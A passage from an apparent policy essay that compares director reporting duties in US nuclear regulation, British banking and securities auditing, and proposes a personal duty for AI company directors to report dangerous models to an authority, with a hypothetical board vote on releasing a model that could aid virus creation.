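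Public officials also have more protection than most directors. A Fed governor serves a term of up to 14 years, and the president can remove her only for cause. Even so, President Trump has been trying to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook since August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause. A company director who needs management's goodwill to get another term is much less secure than Cook, so publishing directors' votes without protecting their seats could lead them to vote unanimously more often instead of more honestly.

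Finally, central bankers explain themselves to legislators who can question them and change their powers. The nearest equivalents for AI developers are Anthropic's Trust, the OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general who supervise it. These overseers should get the votes and reasons in full before the model is released, because they can act on them without alerting competitors. A shorter public version could follow. The Bank of England's eight-year delay would be far too long, since developers replace their models within months. Even a one-year delay would be too late to warn the public about the model in question, so the public would still depend on the overseers for that.

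## Personal duties to report in banking, nuclear power and auditing

A director of a company that makes parts for American nuclear reactors must personally tell the government if she learns of a dangerous defect, even if her colleagues have voted not to report it. Britain places a similar but looser duty on bank directors. American securities law requires auditors to report a serious violation to the regulator if the board ignores it. Current AI laws put the duty to report on the company rather than its directors.

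### Nuclear power

The duty to report comes from section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, reproduced in the US Code as *Compliance with safety regulations* (2016). It binds each individual director and "responsible officer" of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies parts for a licensed nuclear facility. The detailed rules, known as Part 21, are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977). They define a responsible officer as the president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the work. Directors are covered even if they have no other job at the company.

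A director must act when she has information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of the safety rules that relates to such a hazard. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of public health and safety. She must act even if she has no proof and nobody has been hurt.

Section 206 requires her to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "immediately". Part 21 turns that into a sequence:

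1. The company documents that a part departs from its specification. The rules call this "discovery".
2. The company has 60 days to work out whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report.
3. Within five working days of finishing, it must inform a director or responsible officer of any defect.
4. That person must notify the NRC by phone or fax within two days, and in writing within 30 days.

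The NRC might therefore not receive its first notice until nearly ten weeks after discovery. The written report names the person making it, describes the hazard, and gives the number and location of the parts in use. A director can have someone else send the notice, but she remains responsible for it.

A director need not report if she has actual knowledge that the NRC has already been "adequately informed", which under Part 21 means that someone has notified it in writing. One letter can excuse the whole board if every director knows about it. A director who only assumes that management has written to the NRC is not excused, so she should ask for a copy.

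The NRC can fine a director who "knowingly and consciously" fails to report. The maximum is $372,240 per violation, per day, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Willful violations can also be crimes. A director who is only careless cannot be fined, but a company that holds an NRC license can be liable even if it knew nothing.

The best-known case came after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox partly melted down on March 28, 1979. According to the NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), one of the supplier's engineers had warned in November 1977 that plant operators lacked proper instructions for certain small leaks and might interrupt the emergency cooling, which could expose and damage the reactor's core. Operators at Three Mile Island did cut back the emergency cooling.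 The engineer's warning had stayed in internal memos, and nobody had put it through the company's Part 21 procedure.

The NRC counted 115 days of violations at $5,000 a day, or $575,000, but a legal cap reduced the proposed penalty to $100,000. Babcock & Wilcox paid, and the NRC (1980) acknowledged the payment that July. The NRC also told the company to set maximum times for its evaluations and to stop questions about funding from delaying its reports.

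The penalty fell on the company, not on any director. A director who never hears about a memo cannot knowingly fail to report it, so the personal duty depends heavily on the company's duty to pass information up to its directors.

Enforcement later became very weak. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) found that for at least eight years the NRC had not fined plant operators or taken other significant action against them for failing to report defects. NRC inspectors also did not routinely check for such failures.

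Part of the trouble came from an attempt to avoid duplicate reports. Since 1991, the operator of a nuclear plant and its directors have been able to satisfy Part 21 by following separate rules on reporting events. But those rules generally require a report only when a plant loses a safety function. If a defective pump fails and a second pump takes over, the operator may not have to report the failure, and other plants with the same pump may never learn of the defect.

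Companies running at least 28% of American reactors did not normally report defects unless the event-reporting rules required it. In ten months of event reports, NRC staff found 24 that pointed to defects nobody had reported under Part 21. The NRC Office of the Inspector General had closed all the audit's recommendations by 2018, but the provision that lets event reports satisfy a director's duty to report defects was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

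### British banking

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to hold any particular banker responsible. Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance, and the bank must write down what that person is responsible for. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime.

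Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 requires a person to disclose appropriately anything of which either regulator "would reasonably expect notice". The rule applies to executives in senior roles, the chair of the board and the chairs of its main committees. Since 2017 it has also applied to a bank's other non-executive directors, who are exempt from the rest of the senior manager rules.

The trigger is much wider than the nuclear one because it requires neither a defect nor a violation. Senior managers must report without waiting for the regulator to ask, but they have no fixed deadline. Under the FCA's guidance, a senior manager who comes across something outside her own responsibilities may usually assume, unlike a nuclear director, that the responsible colleague is dealing with it, but she should ask if she has doubts.

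Either regulator can impose an unlimited fine or a public censure, and can ban someone from senior jobs in finance. Few published cases involve rule 4, and the most prominent concerns Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 he approved a letter from Barclays telling the FCA that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA concluded that the letter was misleading and that Staley had broken rule 4 and other rules. A tribunal upheld his ban in June 2025 and set his fine at about £1.1 million.

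That case involved an executive and a misleading statement, so it gives little indication of what would happen to an outside director who lost a vote and then said nothing.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) holds directors and senior managers personally accountable in addition to the board's collective responsibility. If a bank's chief risk officer gives the board a bad report, she is accountable for the report, and all the directors are still responsible for what they decided after reading it. An outvoted director who accepts that the decision stands may still have to tell the regulator about the danger it poses.

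Banks must also appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director, to oversee the independence and effectiveness of their arrangements for staff who raise concerns. The champion must make sure the board gets a report on these arrangements at least once a year, but does not investigate individual complaints.

Staley's first penalty was for conduct that tested those arrangements. In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter criticizing a senior recruit and Staley's part in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him to stop. Some weeks later he wrongly believed he had been cleared to continue and told the team to try again, but it never identified the author.

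In May 2018 the FCA and PRA fined the chief executive £642,430. They found that he had a conflict of interest because the letter was partly about him, and that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million that December. Having a champion did not stop him from trying to identify the letter's author, but the regime let regulators penalize him personally.

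### Auditors who must go over the board's head

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies to accounting firms that audit listed companies. It has covered Anthropic's auditor since the company listed in November 2026, but it generally does not cover the auditors of private companies such as OpenAI. If an auditor finds signs of an illegal act, it must tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.

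The auditor must then report formally to the full board if it concludes that:

- the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts
- neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action
- and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard audit opinion.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has not received the copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by Wednesday. The auditor may also resign, but it must still send the report.

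The SEC can fine an auditor that willfully skips this last step, but private parties cannot sue an auditor over what it writes in such a report. Auditors rarely reach that step, because they can usually persuade a board to act by threatening to withhold their opinion. The SEC has more often used section 10A against auditors that failed at the earlier steps, as when KPMG paid about $22 million in 2005 to settle charges over its audits of Xerox.

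Unlike the nuclear rule, section 10A does not require individual directors to report anything. But a board majority cannot keep the matter from the SEC by doing nothing, even if no director breaks with the majority. The rule would be weaker for AI because it depends on the auditor finding an illegal act, and a dangerous release may be legal.

### A reporting duty for AI directors

Proposals for AI developers have mostly stopped short of a personal duty to report. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. This would make someone on the board responsible for asking about danger, but would not by itself create a personal duty to report it to an authority. Early versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer because they would have required a senior officer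 to certify the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

A stronger duty could combine parts of all three regimes:

| | Rule for an AI developer | Closest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound | Each director, the chief executive and the head of safety | Part 21 |
| Trigger | Information reasonably indicating a serious danger that the company has not reported or controlled | Part 21 |
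| Passing information up | The company must give directors serious test results within a fixed time | Part 21 |
| Deadline | Two days after a director learns of the danger, and before any release | Part 21, but stricter |
| Exception | She has seen the company's written report | Part 21 |
| If nobody reports | An outside evaluator must do so within one business day | Section 10A |
| Penalty | A fine for knowingly failing to report | Part 21 |
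| Protection | Nobody can sue her over an honest report | Section 10A, but broader |

The law would need to bind the directors of any organization that controls the developer. Otherwise it would not cover Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's trustees could reasonably be exempt, since they choose directors and do not run the business.

"Serious danger" is too vague to support a fine, so the law should list specific triggers. One would be a company's failure to report an incident as existing law requires. Another would be a model crossing a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework without the required safeguards. A company could avoid the second trigger by relaxing its framework after a bad test, so any such change should also require a report. A missing standard should require one too, as when OpenAI rated Astra critical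 for cyber operations without having the relevant standard.

No American authority is an ideal recipient for a director's report, because California's emergency office, New York's new office and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation all lack a clear power to stop a model. The European Commission is better placed, because its AI Office has technical staff and the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A director's report in the United States might achieve very little unless legislators give some body similar powers.

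Suppose the head of safety tells a seven-member board on a Wednesday that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. This capability crosses the company's threshold, and the required safeguards are not ready. On Thursday the directors vote 4–3 to release the model the following Tuesday.

All seven directors, including the four who had voted for the release, would have to notify the authority by Friday unless the company sent a report and copied it to them. If they all stayed silent, the evaluator would have to report by Monday. That would leave the authority one day to act, so the law should also require a minimum gap between a report and a release.

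A director who is required by law to report has a much stronger answer to a charge of disloyalty than one who is only permitted to, because the first had no choice.

### Whether the duty would work

The nuclear figures give little support to the possible objection that a personal duty would make frightened directors send the authority too many trivial reports. About 2,000 organizations fall under Part 21, but the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 21* estimated only 43 reports a year. An industry group counted about 53, though the NRC replied that this total included reports it had not required. The NRC attributed a recent fall in reports to plant closures and the near completion of new reactors.

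Far fewer companies build frontier AI. If ten developers each sent a report every month, the authority would receive 120 a year. The NRC allows 49 hours of staff time to review each issue, so 120 reports would occupy about three full-time employees. AI reports might take longer to assess, but the workload would still be small compared with the possible harm. Based on the nuclear record, too few reports would probably be a bigger problem than too many, particularly if the authority never penalized anyone for failing to report.

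The duty could also make boards more legalistic. Directors might bring lawyers to every safety discussion, ask staff to put less in writing, or avoid learning anything that they would then have to report. This objection is serious because a penalty for knowing failure gives directors a reason to stay ignorant. Requiring the company to send test results to the board would help, since directors could then hardly avoid learning of them. The authority would also have to inspect the company's internal records, as the NRC is allowed to do, to catch results that never reached the board. Keeping those records would be the main burden. The NRC estimates that companies spend roughly 29,000 hours a year on Part 21, of which 25,200 go to record-keeping and only 3,407 to reporting.

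Some candidates would probably refuse to serve. British bankers warned of similar refusals before the Senior Managers Regime began, when the planned rules would have presumed senior managers responsible for failures in their area unless they could show otherwise. The government dropped that presumption before it took effect but kept the personal duties. Banks have continued to find directors, although it is hard to know who declined.

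An AI developer might find it harder to recruit technical experts, the people a safety board needs most. They would be the directors most exposed to the duty because they can't easily claim that they misunderstood a test. This is a good reason to limit fines to conscious silence and to protect honest reports that turn out to be wrong. A director who reported whenever she was in real doubt would then have little to fear from the duty itself. Someone who still refused the job because she might have to reveal a known danger would be a poor choice for it.

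The lack of a settled technical standard is the hardest problem. Part 21 applies to departures from a written specification, and engineers can check a pump against its specification. No equivalent specification exists for a safe AI model, and two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would give an amateur meaningful help with a virus. A director could therefore be punished for misjudging a question that experts had not settled.

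A technical standard would not remove all doubt about what to report. More than 35 years after Congress passed section 206, nuclear operators and NRC staff still disagreed about which defects to report. British bank directors work without a precise standard, but supervisors talk to large banks constantly, so directors have a fair idea of what regulators expect to be told. AI developers have no comparable supervisor in the United States.

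Legislators could therefore start with a narrow duty covering unreported incidents and breaches of the company's thresholds, where a director can compare a test result with a written rule. They could add a broader duty like the British one once an authority had enough technical staff to tell directors what it wanted to know. The narrow duty would not cover some dangerous models, especially at a company with lax thresholds, but it would cover the virus model, because the company had classed it under its own framework as too dangerous to release without safeguards.
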